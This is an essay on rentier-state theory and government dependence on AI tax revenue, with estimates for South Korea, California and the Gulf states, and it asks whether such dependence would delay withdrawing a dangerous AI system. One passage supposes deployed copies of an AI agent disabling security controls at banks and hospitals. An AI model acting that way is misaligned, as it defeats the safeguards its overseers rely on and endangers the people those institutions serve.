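# Rentier-state dynamics when governments depend on AI revenue

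## Rentier states, AI revenue and the question of withdrawal

A rentier state gets a large part of its revenue from rents, most often payments for oil or gas, instead of from taxing its population. Economists and political scientists have used the idea since 1970 to explain why some oil-exporting governments seem so unaccountable to the people they govern. Several governments now collect growing sums from the AI boom through taxes on chipmakers' profits, investors' gains and the electricity that data centers use. A government that came to depend on that money might behave as oil states do. In particular, it might hesitate to restrict or switch off an AI system that had become dangerous.

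### Rent

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or asset in use. The owner earns it because the asset is scarce or because few people control it. Suppose an oil well costs $20 a barrel to run, counting wages, equipment and an ordinary return for the investors. If oil sells at $70 a barrel, $50 of that is rent. The owner would keep pumping even at $25, so a government can take most of the $50 in royalties or taxes without stopping production.

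Adam Smith argued that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from high prices. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi started from that passage but added Alfred Marshall's caution that pure rent hardly ever occurs, since nearly all income includes some return to effort.

Profits from AI can be part rent and part return on investment. South Korea's finance ministry expects the combined operating profit of chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to reach 638 trillion won in 2026, up from 91 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). Neither company can have multiplied its factories sevenfold in a year, so most of the rise probably comes from the price buyers will pay for scarce chips, and much of that is rent. The rest is a return on the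 years of investment both firms put into their plants, and if the state took the whole gain, investors might not pay for the next one.

### The rentier state and its origin

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy set out the modern idea of the rentier state in a 1970 essay on economic development in Iran. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) traces the literature back to that essay. Mahdavy defined rentier states by the volume of external rent they receive, meaning payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments that go straight to the state. Oil fitted this definition well because its production had little connection with the rest of the economy and drew almost no resources away from other uses.

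Mahdavy dated the change in Iran to roughly 1950–56 and was mainly interested in how oil revenue affected development. As the historian Roger Owen (2008) notes in *One Hundred Years of Middle Eastern Oil*, Mahdavy regarded this revenue as much-needed capital for industry but feared that it could also bring "socio-political stagnation and inertia". Later writers built the political theory on a remark he made only at the end of the essay, that a government able to grow without taxing its citizens becomes independent of them and gains the means to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

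Beblawi's essay, which also appeared in a 1987 volume that he edited with the Italian political economist Giacomo Luciani, tightened the definition. Every economy contains some rent, so he defined a rentier economy as one where rent predominates, which he conceded is a matter of judgment. The rent must also come from abroad, because rent that one citizen pays another only moves money around inside a productive economy, while a large foreign rent can sustain a country that produces little else. In such an economy, few people help create the wealth while the rest distribute or spend it, and the government is the main recipient of the rent. The Arab oil states of the time met all these conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of their labor force.

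Luciani distinguished "allocation" states, which receive a substantial part of their income from oil and distribute it, from "production" states, which have to raise revenue from many kinds of domestic activity. The theory's core claim follows from this distinction. A government that depends on taxes must find out what people earn and collect taxes from them every year. Because people can hide income, leave or resist, rulers have reason to offer concessions, such as a say over spending, in return for cooperation. A government with oil royalties does not need that cooperation, so it has no reason to offer concessions for it. Writers in this tradition summarized the argument by reversing the American revolutionary slogan to "no representation without taxation."

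Rentier governments distribute money to citizens instead of bargaining with them. From the early 1950s, the ruler of Kuwait had the state buy land from notable families at prices that, in Beblawi's account, had little relation to market value, and other Gulf governments later copied the practice. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. The budget became a list of spending promises that required almost nothing of citizens in return.

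Some scholars in the field have criticized the claim. Owen thinks it meaningless to blame oil for the lack of Western-style democracy in the small Gulf states, because oil arrived almost exactly as those states were taking shape and reinforced existing patterns of rule. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that Venezuela was a fairly stable democracy for decades because of its oil. An absence of taxes also doesn't silence everyone. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, people in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia criticized their ruling families for spending so much oil money without being able to defend themselves, and parliamentary life in Kuwait revived.

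Luciani had noticed that rulers of such states come under sharp criticism when they seem not to take full advantage of their income from the rest of the world, a general pattern that this episode fits. Citizens who live on distributed rent may well press their government to keep the money coming, so a decision to withdraw and give up that income could meet resistance from the public as well as from the finance ministry.

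The resource curse is the wider claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, weaker institutions or less democracy. The statistical evidence is disputed, and Smith and Waldner argue that the political form of the curse occurs overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

Some writers on AI have proposed a counterpart, the intelligence curse, in which states and firms that earn their income from AI lose the incentive to invest in people. But no government that collects AI money today is a rentier state by Beblawi's test. In the United States, most of the AI income comes from within the country. South Korea comes closer on that point, since its chipmakers sell largely to foreign customers, but income tax and value-added tax still make up half of the tax revenue its finance ministry expects for 2026.

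### How AI money reaches a government

AI revenue is public money that would fall if AI activity fell. This includes a good deal of revenue that no statute labels as an AI tax, and excludes receipts from AI companies if other businesses would make up the loss.

Corporate tax is the most obvious way for governments to collect AI revenue. Park (2026) reports in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* that the Korean finance ministry expects 216.7 trillion won from corporate tax in 2027, more than the 180 trillion it forecasts from income tax. But high profits do not guarantee high receipts. In 2025 the US Congress passed generous tax breaks for companies' spending on chips, data centers and power supplies. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, found corporate payments falling sharply while profits soared. Part of that loss is temporary,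 because a company that deducts the whole cost of a chip this year cannot deduct it again later.

Governments also tax the people who grow rich from the boom. Shareholders pay tax on capital gains, the profit from selling shares that have risen, and highly paid staff pay income tax on salaries and bonuses. California depends on these taxes more visibly than most. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) cites a September 2026 analysis by the state senate Republicans' fiscal office, which put projected tax revenue over three budget years $53 billion above what the 2025 budget had assumed and linked the rise to AI-driven capital gains. In Korea, bonuses in the chip and financial industries are also raising income tax revenue.

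Data-center taxes apply to buildings, equipment or electricity. Since July 2026 Virginia has charged data-center operators $0.011 per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. At that rate, a site drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. The tax applies whether or not the machines run AI, so only part of it counts as AI revenue. Other states still give up revenue to attract data centers. Marsden cites estimates that Wisconsin's exemptions could cost it $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028.

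A government can also own part of the companies. The Trump administration has taken stakes in Intel and IBM, and in June 2026 it was planning talks with AI companies about giving the public equity, although no legal mechanism for that existed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, a proposal that raises the problem of a regulator with a financial interest in the firm, as Abdullahi (2026) observed in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's headline, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion. It might pay no dividend for years, since fast-growing companies usually reinvest their earnings, and until it did the government could raise cash from it only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

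The last channel is general economic growth. If AI makes firms more productive, production, consumption, incomes and profits all rise, and tax receipts rise with them at unchanged rates. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes this effect as adding to the state's fiscal capacity. Growth could become the largest channel, but it is the hardest to measure because budgets do not separate the value-added tax revenue that AI caused from the rest.

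Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that the American AI boom contributes little to public funds and is partly funded by preferential tax treatment. He also warns that if AI destroys jobs, the tax base will shrink further. Fiscal dependence is the share of a government's budget that comes from one source and cannot quickly be replaced, so it can grow when other revenue falls. If a government raises $10 billion of its $100 billion in revenue from AI and then loses $20 billion in wage taxes, AI's share rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, even though the government collects no more from AI than before.

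The channels would also react to a shutdown at different speeds. Revenue from an electricity tax ends when the machines stop, unless the operator gives them other work. Corporate tax receipts follow profits with a lag of months. Capital-gains receipts depend on investors' expectations, so the withdrawal of one company's system could lower share prices across the industry and reduce government revenue by much more than that company had paid in taxes.

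### Curbing and withdrawal

Withdrawal means switching off or recalling AI systems already in use. Curbing means restricting them without switching them off, for instance by limiting who may use a system, cutting off its internet access or blocking one of its functions. Curbing usually costs less and preserves some of the revenue, which makes it attractive to a government in doubt, but it may not stop the danger.

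In this kind of emergency, a deployed system turns out to be acting dangerously, the evidence is uncertain and there is little time. For example, investigators might find logs showing that some copies of an AI agent used by banks, hospitals and government offices have been disabling security controls. They cannot tell whether this is a fault in one version or something every copy might do. Two more weeks of study would probably settle the question, but the harm might become irreversible in that time.

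The argument depends on the decision being both uncertain and urgent. Even a government dependent on AI revenue would have strong reasons to act if it had conclusive proof that a catastrophe was under way. With a year's warning, it could replace the revenue through new taxes, borrowing or reserves. When the evidence is uncertain, there is nearly always a respectable case for waiting, and an official who prefers to wait for budgetary reasons can make that case without lying, perhaps without noticing the motive.

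### The question

Withdrawing a widely used AI system would disrupt the hospitals and firms that had built their work around it, some of them badly, and a responsible government should take that harm into account. If the danger is slight and the disruption great, delay is the right decision. But a government that depends on revenue from the system might delay longer than the danger justifies.

Suppose an AI system adds $100 billion a year to national income, of which the treasury collects $25 billion in tax. Withdrawing the system costs the country $100 billion a year, including the lost tax. A government that weighs $100 billion against the danger is counting the loss correctly. If ministers count the lost revenue again as a separate loss, they in effect weigh $125 billion and will demand stronger evidence of danger before they act. Part of this extra reluctance can be reasonable, because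 if the treasury cannot find replacement revenue in time, pensions and wages go unpaid, which is a further harm. The more easily a government can replace the revenue, the less of this reluctance is justified.

A test of whether dependence on AI revenue delays withdrawal would compare two governments that face the same danger, with the same evidence and the same disruption to users. One gets 1 percent of its budget from AI and the other 30 percent, and both could replace the lost revenue. If the second government takes longer to withdraw the system, its fiscal dependence is the likely reason.

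Nobody can run that comparison yet, because no government has faced such a choice with a large share of its budget at stake. Even a real case would be hard to interpret, since a ministry that delayed for the sake of revenue would be unlikely to say so. The evidence therefore has to come from governments that depended on other revenue, such as from opium, liquor or oil, and came under pressure to give it up, most of them with years to decide.

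## How much public money already comes from AI

Budgets do not list AI revenue separately, so estimating it means taking the taxes that respond most to AI, such as those on chipmakers' profits or on gains from rising shares, and judging how much of each would disappear if the boom ended. On that basis, South Korea and California each get somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of their revenue from AI. The US federal government, which has more power than any other to switch off the leading systems, seems to depend on AI revenue much less.

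### South Korea

South Korea expects to collect 216.7 trillion won (about $160 billion) in corporate tax in 2027, which would exceed its income tax receipts for the first time since 2012. Park attributes the surge largely to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. The government's budget proposal put tax revenue at 584.4 trillion won and total revenue at 880.8 trillion, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea proposes record budget plan for 2027 to drive growth* (2026). Corporate tax would therefore make up 37 percent of tax revenue and 25 percent of total revenue.

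Those shares overstate the AI part, because banks, carmakers and retailers pay corporate tax too. One rough estimate of the AI part is the increase in corporate tax from 2025, when it brought in about 85 trillion won, to 2027. That increase is about 132 trillion, or 15 percent of all the revenue the government expects in 2027. A second rough estimate uses the chipmakers' profits, which the ministry forecasts at 638 trillion won for the two companies in 2026. A tax of roughly a quarter, close to Korea's top corporate rate, would raise about 160 trillion before credits and deductions, or 18 percent of the 2027 total. The first estimate counts the tax on any rise in other companies' profits as AI money, and the second includes what Samsung earns from phones and televisions.

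Corporate tax receipts lag behind profits. In the first half of 2026 the two chipmakers made 244.9 trillion won in operating profit, yet corporate tax receipts from January to July rose by only 4.4 trillion from a year earlier (Jun 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). Total tax revenue rose by 41.4 trillion over the same months, and much of that came from individuals. Income tax brought in an extra 12.2 trillion, and a surge in share trading more than doubled the ministry's forecast for securities transaction tax, according to Xinhua. The larger gain from corporate tax will come in 2027, when the companies settle their tax bills for 2026.

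South Korea's corporate tax receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024 as the chip market slumped. The drop equaled about a tenth of all the tax the country had collected in 2022, and the government had to revise its forecasts and work with a tighter budget. A fall of the same proportion from the higher level expected in 2027 would cost about 86 trillion won, around a tenth of everything the government expects to receive that year, including social contributions and fees.

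The credit-rating agency Fitch warned in September 2026 that deficits could widen again once the chip cycle returns to normal (Edaily, *삼전닉스가 나라곳간 채웠다…세금 11조에도 날아온 '경고'*, 2026). In December the National Assembly still passed a budget of 825 trillion won, up 13.3 percent from the original 2026 budget (Korea Pro, *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains*, 2026). The previous record increase was 10.6 percent, during the financial crisis of 2009. The government isn't spending the whole windfall. Expected revenue exceeds the budget by more than 50 trillion won, and ministers plan a "Future Fund" for surplus receipts. But part of the money will go to commitments that will outlast the boom, such as health, welfare and employment spending. The budget proposal raised that spending by 9.3 percent.

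### California

In California, public money from AI comes mainly through the personal income tax. That tax supplies nearly 60 percent of the General Fund, the state's main operating account, according to *Revenue Estimates* in the Governor's Budget Summary of January 2026. The top 1 percent of earners, about 176,000 tax returns, paid 37 percent of the tax in 2023 and 50 percent in 2021. Much of their income comes from shares, received as pay or held as investments, so share prices affect the state budget.

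Many technology companies pay employees partly in stock. California taxes each share as ordinary wages, at its price on the day the employee receives it. If an engineer receives 1,000 shares a year at $100 each and pays 10 percent of their value in state tax, the state collects $10,000. If the share price doubles, it collects $20,000 on the same 1,000 shares. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated in December 2025 that stock pay at Californian technology companies accounted for about 10 percent of the income tax that employers withhold, or roughly $10 billion a year. The proportion had been a little over 6 percent three years earlier, CalMatters (2026) reported.

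Revenue from capital gains swings more than share prices because investors tend to sell less in a falling market. Capital gains brought the General Fund $36 billion in 2021 and $12.7 billion in 2023. The governor's staff expect $22 billion to $23 billion a year from 2025 through 2027.

Taxes on stock pay and capital gains make up about 13 percent of a General Fund of $245 billion in 2025–26. Some of that is unrelated to AI, because people also make capital gains on houses, and Apple, one of the companies whose stock pay matters most, earns its money largely from phones. But the total excludes taxes on whatever the AI boom adds to ordinary salaries and bonuses. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that withholding on pay other than stock grew by about 8 percent a year while total pay grew by only 2 percent. It suspected an indirect link to the stock market that the available data could not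 capture.

Major market downturns have set off drops of about 30 percent in California's income tax revenue, spread over several years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). The office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) forecasts $152.4 billion in income tax revenue for 2025–26. A 30 percent drop from that level would be about $46 billion, or 19 percent of the General Fund.

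California's revenue has also grown much faster than its employment. The Legislative Analyst's Office reported that withholding in October 2026 was about 11 percent higher than a year earlier, although payroll employment had grown by only about 7,000 between January and September. In this one respect, California has moved toward the economies Beblawi described, where few people help create the wealth. Unlike the Gulf governments of his day, it still collects the money by taxing residents who vote.

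In its November 2026 outlook, *The 2027-28 Budget*, California's Legislative Analyst's Office concluded that the stock-market boom appears to be a speculative bubble. Technology shares in the Nasdaq-100 index had risen more than 150 percent since late 2022, and income tax collections had grown at twice their historical rate over three fiscal years. Even with that money, the office forecast a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28 and much larger ones afterward. It also modeled a market that peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027. In that scenario, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion, and the state's reserves and borrowing capacity would not cover them.

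The cost of a crash depends heavily on which earlier crash it resembles. In January, the governor's staff estimated that a fall in share prices of more than 20 percent, similar to the one in 2022, would cost $25 billion to $30 billion by the end of the budget period. But the Legislative Analyst's Office noted in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) that after the 2022 decline, income tax revenue over two fiscal years came in $65 billion below budget estimates. The office thought the collapse of internet companies in the early 2000s was a better parallel for current conditions, and put the possible loss at $100 billion.

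Yu (2026) reports in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, relied largely on AI revenue in his June 2026 budget to postpone major cuts to healthcare services, especially for undocumented immigrants. The cuts take effect in 2027 unless his successor, Xavier Becerra, finds other funds. Even without a crash, the deficit could reach $15 billion a year by 2028–29. The state's legislative analyst, Gabe Petek, says closing it would require canceling nearly every expansion of services since 2019–20 or imposing a new tax larger than the state's special income tax on top earners.

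South Korea and California get similar shares of revenue from AI, but California would have more trouble replacing the money. Its constitution requires a balanced budget for the coming year, and the state had already borrowed more than $25 billion to close earlier gaps. South Korea can sell bonds, and its government expects public debt to fall to 48.3 percent of GDP in 2027.

### Other American states and the federal government

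Minnesota projects a balance of $5.7 billion for its 2028–29 budget period, and officials attribute the improved outlook largely to AI-related investment, Marsden reports. Of that sum, $5 billion is carried over from the current period, and officials expect spending to exceed revenue by $1.8 billion in 2030–31. New York raised its tax forecast for the current fiscal year by $8.1 billion in October. Much of the increase came from income tax, after Wall Street firms earned $45.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up 51 percent. The state comptroller credited AI spending, mergers and heavy trading, so only part of New York's gain is AI revenue.

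Virginia's tax on data-center electricity can add up to $600 million a year to a general fund of roughly $30 billion, or about 2 percent. Receipts above that amount go into a separate fund for refunds to the operators. The cap applies however many data centers companies build, which makes this the most contained of these sources. North Carolina expects only $21.4 million in fiscal 2027 from ending a tax exemption for data centers' electricity, but it is more exposed to share prices. North Carolina OSBM's *Consensus Revenue Forecast* (2026) warns that a growing dependence on stock-market gains raises the risk of a sharp fall in income taxes, as in the late 1990s and mid-2000s.

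The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. If federal revenue rose in proportion to GDP, the treasury would be collecting 0.3 to 0.6 percent more because of AI. The figure could be higher, because the federal government taxes the same capital gains and stock pay as California does, or lower, because Congress has allowed companies to deduct the cost of their chips immediately.

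Furman also found that most of the construction money is spent on imports. This partly explains why South Korea, whose economy is much smaller than that of the United States, gets a much larger share of its revenue from the boom. American companies pay for the data centers, and South Korea can tax the profit on the memory chips inside them.

### The Gulf states

Gulf governments are putting oil money into AI. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes how state funds that once invested in American technology companies from a distance came to own parts of the leading AI developers. MGX, an investment company owned mostly by Abu Dhabi, was one of the main backers of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought into Anthropic, as did Qatar's fund in 2025. MGX and the Qatari fund also joined a $20 billion round for Elon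 Musk's xAI.

Since 2025 these governments have also been building data centers at home. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a national AI company, Humain, whose chief executive wants 6.6 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2034. The company estimates that this would be 6 to 7 percent of the world's AI workload. The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 and OpenAI are both partners in Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster.

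So far the investments probably bring in little cash. Oil still supplied about 60 percent of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024. If the stakes pay off, the income will fit Mahdavy's definition of external rent more closely than Korean corporate tax does, because it will come from foreign companies and go straight to the state. The projects are also at risk of attack. During the war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Tehran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

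### Compared with oil states

| Place | Source of the money | Estimated share of revenue | Warning or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2027 | Tax on chipmakers' profits | 15–18 percent of all revenue | Fitch: deficits could widen when the chip cycle turns |
| California, 2025–26 | Capital gains and stock pay | 13 percent of the General Fund; 19 percent at risk in a crash | Legislative Analyst's Office: deficits above $30 billion a year after a crash |
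| Virginia, from 2026 | Tax on data-center electricity | At most about 2 percent of the general fund | General fund can receive no more than $600 million a year |
| Minnesota | Tax on profits and capital gains | Not listed separately | State officials: $1.8 billion imbalance in 2030–31 |
| New York | Income tax, partly on Wall Street pay | Not listed separately; forecast up $8.1 billion | Comptroller also credits mergers and trading |
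| United States, federal | Growth from data centers and share prices | Roughly 0.3–0.6 percent | Furman: most construction money goes on imports |

None of these shares comes near the 90 percent of budget revenue that oil supplied to the Arab states Beblawi studied, or the 60 percent it supplies to Saudi Arabia now. Korean and Californian officials still have to collect most of their money from people and firms with no connection to AI. South Korea's share grew quickly, by some 15 percentage points in two years, so its government has had less time to build its budget around the money than governments that have had oil for decades. The figures also come from the top of a boom, and the shares will fall if the cycle turns, even if nobody decides to curb AI.

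### The governments that earn and the governments that can withdraw

The AI revenue in these budgets comes from different activities, so an emergency measure would not affect them all in the same way. Samsung and SK hynix earn their money when a customer buys chips. If a government ordered a company to switch off a chatbot, the company would already have paid for the chips that run it, so South Korea would lose revenue only if the shutdown led companies to cancel orders for new data centers. A ban on training larger models could therefore do more harm to the Korean budget than the withdrawal of a system that millions of people use, even though the ban would leave every existing system running. Virginia taxes electricity, so it would probably lose more from the shutdown. California could lose revenue from either measure, or even from a rumor that one was coming.

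South Korea also has little power to shut down the AI systems that run on its chips. It can block a foreign AI service on its own territory, and it could stop exporting memory chips. An export ban would slow the construction of new data centers, but chips already installed in Virginia or Texas would keep working. Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is in a similar position. Both governments could stop the growth of AI within months, with great harm to themselves, but they could do almost nothing about a dangerous system if an emergency left them only two weeks to act.

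The Gulf states have a little more control, because they host some of the machines. The authorities in Abu Dhabi could cut the power to Stargate UAE, but they could not stop the same model from running elsewhere. They also need licenses from the US Commerce Department for the advanced American chips they plan to use to expand. OpenAI also runs its most capable open models from data centers in Saudi Arabia, but anyone can download these models, so neither the Saudi government nor OpenAI could recall every copy.

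The strongest American AI systems can be withdrawn by the companies that run them or by authorities that can compel those companies, which in practice means mainly the federal government. California has an AI safety law and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is the only government heavily exposed to AI revenue that also has some direct legal power over the developers. The federal government has more power over them, and its budget is less exposed, at least until it takes the equity stakes it has been discussing. An American official who hesitated to switch off a system today would be more likely to be worried about the stock market, disruption to users or competition with China than about the federal budget.

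The separation of AI revenue from power over AI creates two problems. Governments that earn a lot from AI can still put pressure on the one that decides, and South Korea would have strong reasons to lobby Washington against any measure that reduced chip orders. Washington, meanwhile, has little fiscal reason to consider how its decision would affect other countries' budgets. If an American halt to new data centers caused a slump as deep as that of 2022–24, the South Korean government would lose about a tenth of its expected revenue without having had a vote on the halt.

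## The argument that AI revenue will work like oil revenue

No government depends on AI revenue today the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil revenue, so the claim that AI revenue will change how governments behave is a forecast. Drago and Laine (2025) make it most directly in *The Intelligence Curse*, predicting that states and companies will stop investing in ordinary people once AI can do most of the work those people now do for a living.

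### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that large organizations look after people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and they can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening to revolt. Most governments tax many kinds of work, so they collect more when their citizens become more productive. That gives them a reason to pay for schools, roads and research, run fair courts, and offer a safety net that lets people take risks. Citizens with skills, incomes and legal protection can then press for more.

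Suppose a state spends $10,000 on training an accountant, who earns $20,000 more a year as a result and pays 30 percent of the increase in tax. The state gets its money back in less than two years. If software does the accounting, the state gets nothing back from the training. A government funded by oil is already in roughly this position with most of its citizens, since it can spend just enough to get the oil out of the ground and to the ports.

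One of Drago and Laine's examples is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is weak because minerals still in the ground generate no rent, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames war, political instability and authoritarian rule.

*The Intelligence Curse* compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, to coal or oil rather than to the steam engine or the computer, because it takes immense capital to develop and a few companies and their home states would control it. Those companies could earn enormous sums while employing hardly anyone. Governments would tax them, but income tax revenue would dwindle, and so would the return on educating citizens. Drago and Laine grant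 that parents may well still want human teachers, but they argue that nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools.

Proponents of this argument expect the rentier effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs engineers, soldiers and clerks, whereas AI and robots could eventually replace all of them. Oil also runs out, which gives governments such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to build up other industries. Governments that depend on AI would lack that reason because AI does not run out. Their revenue could still collapse, though, as South Korea's corporate tax revenue did when the chip market slumped after 2022.

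Drago and Laine suggest watching government budgets for signs of the curse. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By their figures, Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, the Congo about a third from mining and Saudi Arabia 75 percent from oil. They write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets look more like these three than like the OECD average.

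Norway, their main example of a country that escaped the resource curse, is a problem for this test. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. South Korea's expected corporate tax share for 2027 is more than double the OECD average, yet its government plans to spend more on welfare. A high share is therefore weak evidence that a government neglects its people. But South Korea doesn't refute the forecast, because its citizens still work and pay much of the tax.

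### The same idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* and the case for token taxes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without people. Voting is the visible means of control, but the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers may matter more.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that most governments rely heavily on their citizens for revenue and so have to nurture skills and innovation. If AI does much of the work, it will also generate much of the revenue, and the state will depend less on its people and more on "AI systems and the profits they generate". Their example of governments that already need their citizens less is the rentier states that Beblawi and Luciani described. They add that AI could also replace police and soldiers, who can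 refuse orders, and officials, who can interpret a harsh rule leniently. Rulers with oil money depend less on taxpayers, but they still need soldiers, police and officials.

They also warn that redistribution could make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays the proceeds to people who have lost their jobs, it relieves poverty, but it also leaves those people dependent for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

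*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) builds on these ideas to propose a surcharge on customers' AI bills. AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes, where a token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would be collected in the country where the customer uses the model, so that countries without AI companies or data centers of their own would also benefit. The paper calls for legislatures to act early, before governments that depend on AI income lose the incentive to protect citizens.

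Such a tax, like one on data-center electricity, would stop raising money almost as soon as the government switched off the AI system. It would also spread AI revenue to many governments that have no power over the developer.

### From neglecting citizens to keeping AI running

These works mainly concern neglect of citizens, which is a different problem from reluctance to withdraw a dangerous system. A government could neglect its people and still shut down an AI that threatened to disable the power grid. Another government might look after its people very well with AI money and hesitate to shut down such a system because that money pays their pensions. So even if Drago and Laine are right about neglect, the conclusion that governments will refuse to withdraw AI needs at least three more premises.

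The argument holds only if AI revenue is a large share of the budget of a government that can order the withdrawal. The US federal government has most of that power but gets very little of its revenue from AI so far, so this premise is a prediction about how its budget will change.

The government also has to lack good replacement revenue. In the future Drago and Laine describe, this follows almost automatically because citizens earn little, which leaves the state few other things to tax. Today, a finance ministry that lost its AI revenue could still raise value-added tax or borrow, at some cost, because most people have incomes.

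Finally, the argument requires the officials who make the decision to give weight to the lost revenue during an emergency. Rentier-state theory offers the least support for this step. It explains how rulers spend money and treat their subjects over decades, but offers little insight into how a minister would respond to alarming logs with two weeks to decide. Fear for their own safety or office would lead many officials to accept the loss. Revenue is more likely to matter when the evidence is ambiguous or the harm would fall mainly on people in another country.

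### Voters

A simple objection to the intelligence curse is that people can still vote after they lose their jobs. Pensioners pay little in wage taxes, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote.

Drago and Laine accept part of this. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are like Norway and that 2024 was the 19th year in a row of declining freedom worldwide. Kulveit and colleagues add that elections could continue while mattering less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws, and as AI-equipped police learn to stop protests before they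 spread.

The objection seems strong for the countries where AI money is now growing fastest, since South Korea and the United States were democracies long before the boom. It does less to show that they would withdraw a dangerous AI system, because voters whose income depended on the system might want to keep it running even if other voters feared it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, financed by AI companies and government investment, that would pay its returns directly to citizens. If such a fund paid each household $3,000 a year, every voter would have a personal stake in AI companies' profits. The government would be less likely to neglect its citizens, but voters would also be less willing to support a shutdown.

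### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states also differ too much to support a simple prediction. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same years, and the president's circle kept the oil wealth.

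Irwin and his coauthors overlook this difference when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's mortality figures alone make that claim very hard to believe.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the contrast to whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt. They assume that ruling elites want above all to stay in power and, within that limit, to keep as much of the rent as they can. Such elites buy support with welfare when they face such a threat, as they did in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies, and otherwise share little. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can take welfare back once the threat passes, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Both points are reasonable, though nobody has yet tested how well such technology would protect a regime from a determined population.

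The contrast weakens the prediction of neglect more than it weakens the worry about withdrawal. A government like Oman's would have made expensive promises to its people and would need the revenue to keep them. In a regime like Equatorial Guinea's, a small group would lose its private fortune without it. Both would have a motive to keep the money coming, and Eibl and Hertog's assumption about staying in power suggests that either would give it up when the danger threatened the rulers themselves.

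### AI could shrink revenue before it adds any

Perhaps the most awkward objection is that AI might reduce government revenue. Work is the main tax base in rich countries. Brookings estimates that labor provides about three quarters of US federal tax revenue. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND, puts the share at about two-thirds. Another RAND study, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), finds that 84 percent of federal revenue came from individual and payroll taxes in 2024. This figure is probably higher because individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains.

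The brief estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would lose the most, and people in such well-paid jobs supply a disproportionate share of federal revenue. RAND's researchers built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell AI at about what it costs to run. Price and Suresh applied the scenarios to a hypothetical economy in which AI had replaced all human labor and to a transition in which it displaced 10 percent of the workforce.

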